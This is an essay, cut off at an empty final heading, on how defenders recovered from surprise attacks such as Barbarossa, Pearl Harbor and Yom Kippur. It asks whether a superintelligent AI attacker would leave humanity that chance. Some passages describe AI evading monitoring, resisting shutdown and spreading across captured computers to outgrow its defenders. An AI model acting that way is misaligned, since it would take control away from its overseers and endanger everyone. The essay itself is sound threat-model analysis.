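# Recovery after strategic surprise, and whether a superintelligent attacker would allow it

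## What strategic surprise is and what counts as recovery

Strategic surprise is an attack at the start of a war that catches the defender unprepared. Three of the worst cases in the twentieth century were Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, Japan's attack on the United States Pacific fleet at Pearl Harbor that December, and Egypt and Syria's attack on Israel on Yom Kippur in October 1973. All three defenders took heavy losses in the opening hours or days, but none lost the war.

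Gray (2005), in *Transformation and Strategic Surprise*, a monograph for the US Army War College, argued that a surprise very rarely does so much damage that the defender cannot recover. He made an exception for a large nuclear attack. His claim is a strategist's judgement rather than a count of cases, and it concerns human attackers. It might not hold for a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy and research.

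### Strategic, operational and tactical surprise

In *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, an essay for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), Azar Gat distinguishes strategic surprise from other kinds by its timing. A strategic surprise comes at the very beginning of a war, while operational and tactical surprises come during one. Attacking on an unexpected part of a long front is an operational surprise, and an ambush is a tactical one. These smaller surprises sometimes fail, because troops already at war expect the enemy to attack them somewhere. Gat counts about a dozen attempts at strategic surprise in the twentieth century and finds that all of them succeeded. His count leaves out attacks that planners called off because the defender looked alert, but he considers this objection minor.

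Strategic surprise is fairly new. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of the Napoleonic era, regarded surprise as basically a tactical device, since large bodies of troops moved too slowly to catch a whole country unawares. Arnold explains in *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* that mechanized armies and air power changed this by letting a state concentrate great force quickly. Wirtz (2024) writes in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* that tactical surprise gives an edge over an opponent who is fighting back, whereas an attacker who seeks strategic surprise hopes to reach its objectives before the opponent fights at all.

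Some writers define strategic surprise more broadly. Arnold would include any unexpected event that upsets the premises of a state's strategy and shifts the balance of power, such as the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, include technologies that overturn a government's planning assumptions, whether or not anyone meant harm. These definitions may help planners, but they are too broad for studying recovery, because a revolution in another country leaves the surprised government with no attacker to stop.

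### Degrees of surprise

Surprise is seldom total. Arnold quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who defines it as the victim not appreciating "whether, when, where, or how the adversary will strike". A defender can be right about some of these and wrong about the rest.

In 1973, Israel was wrong about whether it would be attacked. Israeli and American analysts saw that Egypt and Syria were too weak to regain territory by force, and concluded that they would not attack. *This Isn't the Surprise You Were Expecting* (Cancian 2018) classifies the German attack on the Soviet Union in 1941 as a surprise about when, because the Soviet Union expected a war with Germany eventually. Pearl Harbor is Cancian's example of a surprise about where, because the United States expected Japan to strike British, French or Dutch territories and thought a direct attack on American forces would be suicidal.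 The classic surprise about how is the German blitzkrieg against France. The French had more tanks, and by Cancian's account better ones, but the Germans combined armour with improved communications, motorized infantry and close air support, and advanced faster than their opponents could respond. That campaign opened in May 1940, eight months into the war, so it was strictly an operational surprise, but it shows that a defender can expect an attack and still have no idea what it will be like.

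Each kind of surprise also varies in size. American leaders were surprised to discover Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962. Arnold points out that the surprise would have been greater if the missiles had become operational before anyone found them, and greater still if the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had announced them first. Being aware of a threat also does not always mean being ready for it. American forces in the Philippines learned of Pearl Harbor nine hours before Japanese aircraft reached them, but the Japanese still found American planes lined up on the ground, wingtip to wingtip.

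Strategic surprise usually happens despite warnings. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) blames political leaders' disbelief rather than a lack of warning from intelligence services. That disbelief seems more excusable before an attack than after it, because true signals arrive mixed with false ones, and an army massing on a border may be there to bluff, train or defend.

How much harm a surprise does is a separate question from how unexpected it was. Gray borrows an example from the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart, the attack at Messines in Belgium on June 7, 1917. The British had bombarded the German lines for more than two weeks, so the Germans knew an assault was coming. Nineteen mines exploding under an overwhelming barrage still stunned the defenders long enough for the British to take their limited objectives. Liddell Hart described this as surprise effect without surprise.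 A defender can also be caught completely unaware and lose little that it cannot replace. Gray concludes that although the attacker controls the surprise, the defender largely controls its consequences, and much of the case for second chances depends on the defender having that control.

### What a defender has to work with

Ready forces are the troops, weapons and systems able to act when the attack begins. Mobilizable resources are the people, industry, money and allies that a defender can turn into forces, given time. The first attack mostly hits ready forces, because they are the immediate threat to the attacker. The damage to mobilizable resources varies widely between wars.

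*Military Readiness* (Betts 1995) divides readiness into three kinds. Operational readiness is the ability to fight immediately. Structural readiness is the number of organized units, which add to a state's power but need time to prepare in a crisis. Mobilization readiness consists of the plans and arrangements that shorten the time needed to rebuild a large military. Operational and structural readiness compete for the same money, so a state that spends heavily on immediate fighting ability will have fewer units to prepare later. For most of its history, the United States gave operational readiness lower priority. Its forces were unready for the wars that came and suffered severe setbacks in the early battles.

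Whether a force counts as ready or mobilizable depends on the date. Most of Israel's army consists of reservists, whom Israel cannot keep mobilized for long. On an ordinary day, most of the army is therefore mobilizable rather than ready, though it can become ready much faster than a shipyard can build a fleet.

Strategic depth is the space, or other separation, between the first point of attack and what the defender must not lose. Nadia Schadlow, in Engelsberg Ideas' *The importance of strategic depth*, explains that the further an enemy must travel to reach a government or its vital resources, the longer the defender has to adapt, recover and counterattack. Gray similarly argues that Britain in 1940 and the Soviet Union in 1941 would have fallen as France did if water and distance had not given them time. One country can have depth on one front and none on another. In 1973 the Sinai Peninsula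 lay between Egypt's army and the Israeli heartland, but on the Golan Heights, facing Syria, Israeli civilians lived close behind the line.

Physical distance is no longer a sufficient measure of strategic depth, because it doesn't protect against an attacker who is already inside. Schadlow cites the Ukrainian drones that came out of cargo containers to strike bombers deep inside Russia, and the Chinese hacking effort known as Volt Typhoon, which sought footholds in American energy, water and communications networks. Small Wars Journal's *Strategic Depth Reimagined* (2025) accordingly defines depth as distance in space, time or thought that lets a state absorb a shock and mobilize before the outcome is settled. By that definition, a spare communications network can provide depth, and so can a factory that the attacker does not know about.

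### Surviving, regaining and winning

Recovery means that the defender stops the attack and regains the ability to pursue its own aims, whatever its losses. This requires more than survival, but the defender does not have to win.

Egypt's state and government survived Israel's surprise attack in June 1967, but Egypt lost all of Sinai and could not retake it during that war. South Korea, which North Korea invaded in 1950, had regained most of its lost territory by the 1953 armistice but did not win the war. After Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States won its war by a wide margin. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, notes that almost four years after the attack, the United States emerged as the dominant power in shaping the post-war order.

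The Israeli case is less clear-cut because the attacker wanted something other than territory. Arnold quotes Henry Kissinger, then the American secretary of state, as saying that President Anwar Sadat of Egypt aimed at "shaking belief in Israel's invincibility and Arab impotence". An attacker with such an aim can achieve it in the first days and keep the gain even if the defender then makes a full military recovery. Recovery therefore describes the defender's position and does not by itself mean that the attacker failed.

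Rescue is recovery that depends mainly on outside forces. Kuwait is a clear example. Iraq overran it in 1990, and an American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out the following year. Most recoveries involve some outside help, so deciding which ones count as rescue takes judgement. The distinction matters because rescue requires someone outside the attack who is able and willing to help. If the defender were humanity as a whole, no human ally would remain outside.

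### Superintelligence and the three conditions

Superintelligence remains hypothetical, and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that there is no generally agreed technical threshold for its arrival. It would go beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that matches or exceeds human performance on most cognitive tasks. Google DeepMind has described superintelligence by comparing it with groups rather than individuals. According to Mediafax's summary of the analysis, *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*, such a system could consistently outperform teams of specialists in almost every field, including in research that now takes years. This standard is more relevant to war because states fight through general staffs, ministries and design bureaus, which together might still defeat an AI that could outthink any single general.

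Some people close to the technology think superintelligence is near. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote in November 2026 that it "is arriving". *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports his view that the remaining gaps are more in practical know-how, infrastructure and experimentation than in intelligence. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) cites experts who say it may come as soon as 2027. These are forecasts, and Wang's company is trying to build the technology. The question of recovery would be the same even if superintelligence were decades away.

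A superintelligence might attack because a government or group directed it to, or because it pursued aims its makers never intended. The second case is a form of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. This definition assumes that recovery would be very hard, so it can't be used as evidence of that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cited by Outlook India, ties loss of control to future systems that could evade monitoring, pursue long-term plans and resist shutdown. The report judged that existing systems were not capable enough in these areas to cause loss of control, and experts disagree about how likely it is.

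Whoever the attacker is, recovery has three conditions:

- Something left: ready forces or mobilizable resources survive the first blow, along with an authority able and willing to direct them. Willingness is part of the condition. Cancian observes that the French army gave up in 1940, although it had fought on after similar setbacks in 1914.
- Time to use it: the attack slows, stops or has far enough to go that the defender can turn what is left into forces before it loses what it cannot do without.
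- A way to counter the attacker: the defender can find weapons, tactics or some other means that work against this opponent, including against methods it has never met before.

The defender needs all three, so an attacker has to remove only one. A large nuclear attack, which Gray treats as an exception, could remove the first and the second within hours. The attackers of 1941 and 1973 did great damage but left their victims with all three. A superintelligent attacker might not. Gray's confidence depends on the defender controlling the consequences of surprise. If an attacker could predict the defender's responses better than the defender itself can, it could plan for those consequences in advance.

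## What a first blow gains and why the gain fades

James Wirtz's theory of surprise builds on the work of Michael Handel of the US Naval War College. Two of its five propositions bear on recovery. One is that an attacker who achieves surprise briefly meets no active resistance. The other is that "war returns as surprise fades", after which relative strength counts again. Wirtz also argues that it is mostly weaker parties who gamble on surprise.

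### War without an opponent

Clausewitz described war as a duel, in which each side faces an enemy who hits back. Wirtz, in *Theory of Surprise*, argues that surprise suspends the duel. He gives the example of a unit driving down an autobahn to seize an objective. Against an alert defender, its commander must allow for roadblocks, blown bridges and artillery already aimed at the road. If the defender does not know that war has begun, the commander can calculate the arrival time from distance and speed. The strategist Edward Luttwak, whom Wirtz quotes, called war without a reacting enemy "mere administration". Vehicles still break down and units still get lost, but the enemy is not adding to these problems.

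While the surprise lasts, an attacker can do things it would be too weak to do in an open fight. Commandos are lightly armed and usually outnumbered, so they would lose a pitched battle against competent regular troops, but they can wreck a headquarters whose guards are not expecting them.

In an article for Military Strategy Magazine, Wirtz applied the theory to the Hamas attack on Israel of October 7, 2023. About 4,000 raiders crossed the border from Gaza in some 30 places while Israeli border units were at half strength because of a holiday. Wirtz believes that Hamas meant to take and hold the land between Gaza and the West Bank, which it could not have hoped to do against an alert Israeli army. The raiders got about halfway to the West Bank, killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages.

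Soldiers more often describe surprise as a force multiplier, meaning that it makes each unit count for more in a fight. Clark (1987) calls it a "highly effective combat multiplier" in the US Army monograph *The Essential Elements of Operational Surprise*, and Handel himself tended to use the same language. The two ideas lead to different expectations. Suppose that 50 units attack 100 units of equal quality. If surprise doubles the attacker's strength, the fight is even, and if it adds only half, the attacker is still weaker. If the 100 defenders are asleep or somewhere else, the ratio doesn't matter, and the attacker can go as far as its fuel and the hours of daylight allow. But it will be in much worse trouble when the defenders turn up, because it may then be deep in hostile territory with half their strength.

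Wirtz presents the missing opponent as an ideal type that real attacks only approach. On October 7, the few defenders of some bases and kibbutzim near Gaza deterred or slowed the raiders, while those at others could not. The same surprise attack can therefore meet effective resistance in one place and little or none a few kilometres away.

### How war returns

The advantage of surprise starts to fade as soon as the victim understands what is happening. The first wave of Japanese aircraft over Pearl Harbor seems to have suffered few losses. By the time the second wave left, about two hours later, the Japanese had lost 29 aircraft, even though the first wave had already damaged the island's defences. On September 11, 2001, passengers on the fourth hijacked airliner learned by telephone what had probably happened to the others. They stopped the hijackers, who were too few to keep control of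 the aircraft once the passengers knew they were in a fight.

How quickly the gain fades depends on how fast the news reaches people who can act on it, and on whether they have the means to act. When Hamas attacked, Israel had a large army beyond the border zone, and within weeks that army was fighting inside Gaza. As in 1973, Israeli analysts had dismissed warnings because they thought the attacker was too weak. Wirtz points out that their estimate of the military balance was accurate. They wrongly assumed that Hamas would have to fight through the Israeli army before it could reach anyone else.

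Wirtz notes that the fading of surprise does not help the victim if the first blow has already brought the attacker complete victory. The theory also depends on the victim being the stronger side, which will probably win once surprise fades and both sides can fight. If the attacker is stronger, the defender will probably lose that fight. A superintelligent attacker could win completely with its first blow or be the stronger side, so the theory alone gives no assurance that humanity would get a second chance.

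### Measuring the gain

The theory does not predict how large the initial advantage will be or how many days it will last. Clausewitz made an early attempt to judge its size in *On War*, where he listed four gains from attacking an army dispersed in its quarters. The defender gives up ground because it has to assemble further back, it loses some of its quarters at once, its units fight piecemeal on their way to join the others, and the whole army is discouraged for a time. He then reviewed six successful surprises of this kind. At Tuttlingen in 1643, a French corps of 16,000 lost 7,000 men and its general. In Alsace in 1674, an allied army of 50,000 lost at most 3,000. Clausewitz thought only two of the six were worth as much as winning a battle.

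In *Stratagem* (1969), Barton Whaley, an American researcher on deception, assembled a much larger collection, 168 operations from wars fought between 1914 and 1968. He tried to include every case of strategic surprise or deception, and found 68. He added 47 smaller examples and 53 operations that involved neither surprise nor deception. For each operation where he could find both sides' losses, he calculated the ratio between them, then averaged the ratios.

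In the 87 operations with surprise, the side that began the action suffered one casualty for every 14.5 on the other side. In the 51 without surprise, it suffered one for every 1.7. Much of this gap comes from a few operations that ended in mass surrenders, since Whaley counted prisoners as casualties. He therefore dropped about a tenth of the cases, half from each extreme. The averages fell to 1 to 5.3 with surprise (79 cases) and 1 to 1.1 without it (45 cases). These groups add up to 124 operations, but Whaley gives the total as 122.

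Greater surprise generally went with a casualty ratio more favourable to the attacker. Whaley graded the intensity of surprise from zero to five, and the victim's casualties for each attacking casualty rose from 1.1 at zero to 11.5 at five, with a dip at level four. The victim suffered an average of 6.3 casualties for each attacking casualty when deception helped achieve the surprise, and 2 when it did not.

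Whaley also found that, in operations after the First World War, attackers who achieved surprise and met or exceeded their goals had, on average, only 1.1 to 1.2 times the defender's strength. In this group of operations, only 4 of the 67 surprise attacks ended in defeat, compared with 20 of the 34 attacks without surprise. Whaley concluded that an attacker without surprise needed about twice the defender's strength, and that surprise broke the usual link between force and success. This is roughly what one would expect if Wirtz is right about the missing opponent.

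These numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily. Whaley called his treatment of casualties a "cursory look", and he did not separate the effect of surprise from that of strength, terrain or skill. A well-trained army, for example, may be better both at achieving surprise and at keeping its soldiers alive. He also warned that his collection contained too few operations without surprise or deception. In his introduction to the 2007 reprint, he lists lopsided casualties among the clues that surprise or deception has occurred. If he used that clue to sort his cases, some of the link between surprise and lopsided casualties is a result of the sorting.

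Whaley also used "strategic surprise" more broadly than Gat does, including the openings of campaigns and major battles, such as the Normandy landings of 1944, which came almost five years into the war. So his figures are better evidence about surprise in general than about attacks that begin wars.

Even an accurate casualty ratio would not show which side recovers. Whaley cites estimates of 3 to 3.5 million German military dead on the Eastern Front in the Second World War, against perhaps 12 to 13.6 million Soviet dead. Germany lost the war despite a ratio of about four to one in its favour.

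Trevor Dupuy, an American military historian who built mathematical models of combat, tried to measure how surprise changes fighting power and how long the change lasts. The Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare* (2017) describes his reasoning that surprise lets the attacker move more freely, makes it less vulnerable, and makes the defender more vulnerable. The institute's *The Combat Value of Surprise* (2016) gives the values he chose. In his 1977 model, complete surprise multiplied the attacker's combat power by about 2.24 and minor surprise by 1.10. A simpler version from 1990 used almost the same range. The effect lasted three days and declined by a third each day.

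If the decline applies to the extra strength, complete surprise multiplies the attacker's power by 2.24 on the first day, 1.83 on the second and 1.41 on the third, and then stops helping. An attacker with half the defender's numbers would be slightly stronger than the defender on the first day (112 to 100) and slightly weaker on the second (about 91 to 100). On these figures, the outnumbered attacker has about a day to do something that will still matter after the surprise wears off.

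Dupuy gave his values to decimal places, but they rest partly on judgement. He compared the results of battles with his model's predictions and judged how much of the difference was due to surprise. Analysts also had to judge whether a given surprise was complete, substantial or minor. Dupuy never checked the multipliers against his own data, although Chris Lawrence, the president of the Dupuy Institute, later ran tests on larger databases. According to a critique published by the institute, Dupuy's results also depend on his whole system for calculating combat power, so his multipliers may not work in anyone else's model. The multipliers are also for tactical surprise in battle. The effects of a surprise that destroys a country's air force, or cuts its government off from its army, may last much longer than three days.

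Whaley's figures measure losses and Dupuy's measure fighting power, so they can't be combined. Both suggest that surprise helps an attacker a great deal at first, but neither explains why an attack that has gone well for weeks would stop.

### The culminating point

After the defender's shock has passed, an attack can slow down even if the attacker keeps winning. It reaches its culminating point when the attacker becomes too weak to continue the offensive. Clausewitz thought most attacks reached this point unless peace came first, because advancing gradually drains an army's strength.

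The first reason the gain fades is distance. Clausewitz compared a conquering army to a lamp whose oil sinks further from the flame. When the round trip takes twice as long, a fixed number of trucks delivers half as much each day, and the trucks burn more of the fuel they could have delivered. Meanwhile, the defender is usually falling back towards its own depots and factories.

Equipment wears out as an army advances. Clausewitz wrote before engines, but mechanized armies have this problem badly, since tanks and trucks need more repairs the further they drive, and the advance leaves the main workshops far behind. Soldiers also fall ill or get hurt, and their replacements have to travel as far as the supplies do.

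The attacker also has more ground to hold. It must garrison towns, guard roads and watch any fortress it has bypassed. Clausewitz reckoned that a fortress near the supply line tied down a force at least twice the size of its garrison. If an army of 100 units leaves one unit behind for every ten kilometres of road, it has 60 at the front after 400 kilometres, even if it has lost no soldiers. The longer road has longer flanks, where even a small raid can do serious harm.

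Politics may also erode the attacker's early gain. Other states may help the defender because they fear the attacker will threaten them next, and the defender may fight harder as its danger grows, just when the winning side begins to relax.

At the culminating point, the attacker has just enough strength left to defend what it has taken. Clausewitz expected an attacker that pressed on to face a reaction, usually one much more violent than the original blow. Defence is normally the stronger form of war, but an exhausted attacker gets few of its benefits. It can use the ground, but it has few prepared positions and the local people are against it. The German halt before Moscow in December 1941 is a well-known modern example. Attackers often go too far because their objective lies ahead of them and nobody can measure precisely how much of their superiority remains.

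Surprise can bring the culminating point closer, since troops who meet no resistance may outrun their supplies. Wirtz thinks the weakness of the Hamas plan was probably transport and logistics, because the raiders could not reach the West Bank in a single day.

Clausewitz did not treat any of this as a law. An advancing army may also gain strength if it captures supplies and provinces, wins over the defender's allies, or makes the defender lose heart. He thought captured territory helped only slowly and indirectly, and that the losses usually outweighed the gains. But he knew of exceptions, such as campaigns in which Napoleon kept his superiority until the enemy fell.

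### A worked example

A simple invented example shows how these rates decide the outcome. An attacker has 100 units of strength and loses a net 1 a day after reinforcements. Its first blow leaves the defender with 40 units, and the defender gains a net 2 a day as it mobilizes. After *t* days the attacker has 100 − *t* units and the defender has 40 + 2*t*. They are equal when

40 + 2*t* = 100 − *t*

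which gives 3*t* = 60, or day 20. Each side then has 80 units. Put another way, the defender starts 60 units behind and closes the gap by 3 a day.

The defender does not recover if, by day 15, the attacker has taken or destroyed whatever the defender cannot do without, such as its government or its main industrial region. The attacker still leads by 85 units to 70 on that day. The defender is less than a week from parity, but the resources it has not yet mobilized are of no use once the war is over.

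Strategic depth matters because it delays the attacker's arrival at its objective. An attacker that advances 40 kilometres a day reaches an objective 600 kilometres away on day 15. It arrives on day 20 if the objective is 800 kilometres away, or if the defender slows the advance to 30 kilometres a day over the original 600 kilometres.

A few days can matter in practice too. In May 1940, according to Clark, French commanders expected the Germans to pause at the river Meuse to regroup and bring up artillery. The first French reinforcements were not due there until May 14, but the Germans deployed three days faster than the French thought possible and were at the river preparing to cross by May 13.

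The attacker in the example may have to stop well before day 20, because equal strength is seldom enough to keep an offensive going. If it needs 1.5 times the defender's strength, it reaches its culminating point on day 10, when it has 90 units against the defender's 60, so it cannot finish on day 15. If it needs twice the defender's strength, the figure Whaley suggested for attacks without surprise, it has to stop on day 4.

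The result is completely different if the attacker grows. Suppose it adds 5% to its strength each day and the defender still gains 2 units:

| Day | Defender | Shrinking attacker | Growing attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 50 | 95 | 128 |
| 10 | 60 | 90 | 163 |
| 15 | 70 | 85 | 208 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 265 |
| 30 | 100 | 70 | 432 |

The growing attacker gains 5 units on the first day and more on every day after that, so the defender never catches up. Delay now helps the attacker, and extra depth only postpones the defender's defeat. Even if the defender also grew by 5% a day, the attacker would keep its lead of 2.5 to 1 while both kept growing. The defender would have to grow faster than the attacker to catch up. At 7% a day, it would draw level after about 49 days, if it survived that long.

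An army that grows by 5% a day doubles in about two weeks, and no human army could keep that up for long. An attacker made of software might, by spreading to captured computers and using them. The defender's chances depend more on whether the attacker could do this fast enough, and whether more computing would give it more power in the physical world, than on how much damage the first blow does.

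Among other simplifications, the model treats strength as a single quantity, although units differ in skill, morale and equipment. According to the Dupuy Institute, Dupuy believed that any combat model without human factors would be inaccurate. The model also puts every unit in the same place. Clausewitz pointed out that the forces that count are those at the front or at the decisive points. A defender with 80 units scattered across a continent might have only 20 where it needs them.

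The daily rates are fixed, but in a real war each side tries to change the other's. A second blow against factories, railways or recruiting centres could cut the defender's gain from 2 units a day to nothing, and parity would then come on day 60 instead of day 20. The defender could bring parity forward by raiding the attacker's supply line, or by learning to counter the attacker's methods, which would make its own remaining units more effective. Allies might also join either side.

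The model also leaves out each side's willingness to keep fighting. A government could surrender on day 3 with 46 units left and more on the way, and the equation would still show it drawing level on day 20.

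## How the Soviet Union used space and reserves in 1941

Germany and its allies invaded the Soviet Union on June 22, 1941, in Operation Barbarossa. *Rejecting Catastrophe*, Megargee's study of the German high command, puts the invading force at 3 million Germans and half a million allied troops, with 600,000 vehicles and 625,000 horses. The Soviet armed forces had about 5.5 million men and lost most of that number over the next six months. The country also lost much of its best farmland and heavy industry. Even so, the Germans failed to take Moscow, and by the end of December they were retreating from it.

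### The scale of the first blow

The Germans gained control of the air almost at once. By July 1 they had killed or captured more than 400,000 Soviet soldiers in the central sector alone.

The worst Soviet losses came in encirclements. German tank and motorized divisions broke through on either side of a Soviet force and met behind it, and the slower infantry then closed in. *The Soviet-German War 1941-1945* (Glantz, 2001) lists three Soviet armies trapped west of Minsk in the first weeks, two near Uman in the summer, four around Kiev in September and eight near Viazma and Briansk in October. According to Megargee, the Germans took more than 600,000 prisoners at Kiev and more than 685,000 in the October battles.

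Glantz estimates that the Soviet forces lost at least 2.8 million men by October 1 and 1.6 million more by the end of the year. Together, these losses equal about 80% of their strength in June. The official Soviet count for 1941 is similar, at 4.3 million casualties, including 3 million killed, captured or missing.

Soviet factories built nearly 30,000 tanks and more than 40,000 military aircraft between 1930 and 1940. Harrison (2009), in *Industry and the Economy*, finds that a high proportion of the weapons in service when the war began were lost immediately or proved unusable.

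The damage to the resources the Soviet Union could mobilize was just as serious. Harrison (2005), in *The USSR and Total War*, estimates that Soviet national output fell from $417 billion in 1940 to $274 billion in 1942, at 1990 prices, while German output rose from $387 billion to $417 billion. In two years the Soviet economy went from slightly larger than Germany's to a third smaller. Barber and Harrison (2006), in *Patriotic War, 1941 to 1945*, add that production of food, fuel and metals had fallen by half or more by 1942.

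### What distance did to the German army

By December 1941 the Germans had advanced as much as 1,220 kilometres in a straight line. Glantz compares this with about 480 kilometres in Poland in 1939 and 800 in western Europe in 1940. Germany's first objectives in the Soviet Union were Leningrad, Moscow and the Donets basin in Ukraine. Megargee places these 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres from the starting line, so an advance as deep as the one in 1940 would not have reached them.

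Railways would normally carry most of an army's supplies over such distances. But Soviet tracks had a different gauge, so German trains could not use them until engineers had altered the line. The Germans relied heavily on trucks in the meantime, but Soviet roads were too poor for the traffic. The number of working transport vehicles fell by 25 to 30% in the first month. Horses were also wearing out, and by late July the armies were complaining of shortages of fuel and ammunition.

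These losses mattered more than the size of the German army would suggest, because most of its soldiers moved on foot. According to the publisher's summary of David Stahel's history of the campaign, the attack depended almost entirely on the motorized panzer groups, large formations built around tank divisions. When their vehicles broke down, the Germans lost the speed they needed to encircle Soviet forces.

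According to Glantz's figures, the invaders had lost 686,000 men by November 1, a fifth of the force they had committed. They had also lost 65% of their tanks and up to two-thirds of their motor vehicles. The German army command rated its 136 divisions in the east as equal to 83 at full strength.

The main front from the Baltic to the Black Sea also grew longer, from about 1,320 kilometres in June 1941 to about 2,050 kilometres by the autumn of 1942, so each German division had over 50 percent more ground to cover.

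### Replacing a lost army

Distance wore the Germans down, but they would still have taken Moscow if they had met no new armies on the way. German planners had estimated that the Red Army had 2 million men. It had more than 5 million, many of them too far back for the first attack to reach. The German plan depended on destroying the bulk of the Red Army near the western border, where German intelligence had overestimated the number of Soviet units by 30 to 50%.

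The Soviet authorities called up another 5.3 million men by July 1, in little more than a week. By August 1 they had formed 17 new field armies and 144 new divisions, and they had 401 divisions in total despite having lost 46.

Franz Halder, chief of the German army's general staff, wrote in his diary on August 11 that the Germans had reckoned with about 200 enemy divisions and had already counted 360. "If we smash a dozen of them," he wrote, "the Russians simply put up another dozen." Megargee warns that Halder edited the diary heavily after the war, so it is not a perfect record of what he thought at the time.

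By Glantz's count, the Soviet Union raised 821 "division equivalents" and lost 229 between the invasion and the end of 1941, or more than three for each one lost. The first figure combines 688 divisions and 266 brigades, with two brigades counted as one division. The totals overstate Soviet fighting power because many new units were poorly armed and badly led. With most of the pre-war army gone, the Soviet command adopted a simpler organization that inexperienced officers could manage while they learned.

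The Soviet Union also wasted many of its reserves. From June to September, Stalin and the high command repeatedly ordered counterattacks that their troops could not carry out. Glantz concludes that the leadership overestimated its own forces and underestimated the Germans. Soviet attacks near Smolensk in August helped to persuade Hitler to turn from Moscow towards Kiev, but further attacks near Smolensk in late August and September left the road to Moscow weakly defended, which contributed to the disasters of October.

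### The halt before Moscow

The German offensive against Moscow, Operation Typhoon, began on September 30 and soon tore a gap 480 kilometres wide in the Soviet line. The Soviet authorities mobilized 440,000 civilians to dig defences in front of the city and sent militia and internal security troops to hold them. Meanwhile, the Germans broadened their attack instead of concentrating on Moscow. Then the autumn rains turned the roads to mud, as they did every year, and by mid-October the Germans were stuck.

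While the Germans waited for the ground to freeze, their average infantry division was at 65% of its full strength and their average armoured division at 35%. Halder still wanted to reach a line at least 250 kilometres beyond Moscow. When he met representatives of the army groups in November, the north and south wanted to stop for the winter, and the centre thought they could try for Moscow but nothing more. Their chief supply officer warned Halder that supplies were precarious. Halder agreed that the worry was justified, but replied that war also took a little luck.

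The attack resumed on November 15 and stalled in early December. The Germans had reached their culminating point with Moscow in sight. They had no fortified positions to fall back on, and too little fuel and too few horses to pull out their heavy weapons.

On November 24 the Soviet high command ordered its newest reserves forward. Many of the reserve divisions included experienced troops from Siberia, whom Stalin released after learning that Japan did not intend to attack. Soviet forces in the west now numbered more than 4 million men, even though they had lost over 2 million since the end of September. German intelligence thought the Soviets were too exhausted to attack.

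The Soviet counteroffensive began on December 5 and surprised the Germans. At the points they had chosen to attack, the Soviet commanders had gathered twice as many men as the Germans and a nearly equal number of tanks. Encouraged by the first results, Stalin extended the offensive to the entire front. Glantz writes that in January and February the Red Army drove the Germans back 130 to 190 kilometres along a wide stretch of the front. But it was too weak to destroy them everywhere at once, and its offensive had stalled by the spring.

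Historians have argued about whether Hitler lost his chance to take Moscow by attacking Kiev first. Glantz argues that he did not, because a direct advance on Moscow in September would have met Soviet forces that had not yet worn themselves out in failed attacks, and would have left more than 600,000 Soviet troops on the Germans' southern flank. He also argues that the ten reserve armies that helped to save Moscow would have been available a month earlier. This is less convincing, because he dates the deployment of those armies to November and December but accepts that an earlier German offensive might have reached the city soon after mid-October.

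The defence of Moscow stopped the first German offensive, but it did not complete the Soviet recovery. In Glantz's judgement, Germany could no longer win the war on the terms Hitler had set. It still kept the initiative for most of 1942, when its armies advanced to Stalingrad and the Caucasus. The Soviet Union took the initiative for good only with the Stalingrad counteroffensive, which began on November 19, 1942, seventeen months after the invasion.

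### Moving the factories

The Soviet Union could keep raising armies through those seventeen months only if it could arm them. Many of its defence factories were in the west, where the invaders could reach them. Its war planners had assumed that the army would fight at the frontier, so nobody had prepared to move the factories.

Soviet officials improvised an evacuation of industry from the first days of the war. On the second day, Stalin told the managers of the Kirov tank factory in Leningrad to look into moving to the Ural Mountains. On the third day, he ordered the evacuation of the country's main rolling mill for tank armour, at Mariupol, and set up a committee to move industry out of the war zone. Harrison argues that these orders make sense only as insurance against a deep invasion and a long war.

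The Soviet Union moved more than 1,500 enterprises by the end of 1941. Almost half went to the Urals, and most of the others went to areas along the Volga, western Siberia or Soviet central Asia, including Kazakhstan. A smaller wave followed when the Germans advanced again in 1942. By a rough estimate, the evacuation involved up to an eighth of the assets of Soviet industry.

Deciding when to move a factory, and how far, was difficult. Dismantling it too early stopped production of weapons that the army needed, but if workers waited too long, the Germans captured it. Sending machinery a long way east tied up wagons on railways that were also carrying troops and supplies west, while a shorter move risked having to be repeated. Some destinations were completely unprepared for the machinery and workers that arrived.

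Evacuated factories restarted at very different speeds. The Kharkov tractor factory left in October 1941 and was delivering tanks again after seven weeks. Some others evacuated that year were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers. Managers in Cheliabinsk, in the Urals, needed a heavy press to make parts for tank turrets. Installing one normally took four to six months. They brought camp beds and food into the plant so work could continue around the clock, and had the press running within a fortnight.

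Harrison compares Soviet weapons production with his estimate of the German production available for the Eastern Front. A figure above 1 means that the Soviet Union had or made more:

| Soviet-to-German ratio | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Rifles and carbines | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Guns | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
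| Combat aircraft | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The ratios are approximate, because Harrison had to assume that 90% of German soldiers and weapons went east in these years. They still show that the Soviet Union increased its lead in combat aircraft and overtook Germany in tanks in 1942, with a much smaller economy.

Mass production made this possible. In the 1930s the Soviet government had forced its defence industry to adopt standard designs and interchangeable parts, despite resistance from engineers who preferred to improve each design locally. Most of the tanks and aircraft built in that decade were of little use in 1941, but building them had prepared the factories and their workers for mass production. By 1943 the average weapon cost three-fifths of what it had in 1940. Harrison (1998) calculates in *The Soviet Union* that output per worker tripled in the defence industry between 1940 and 1944,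 while it fell in the civilian economy.

### Why the economy did not collapse

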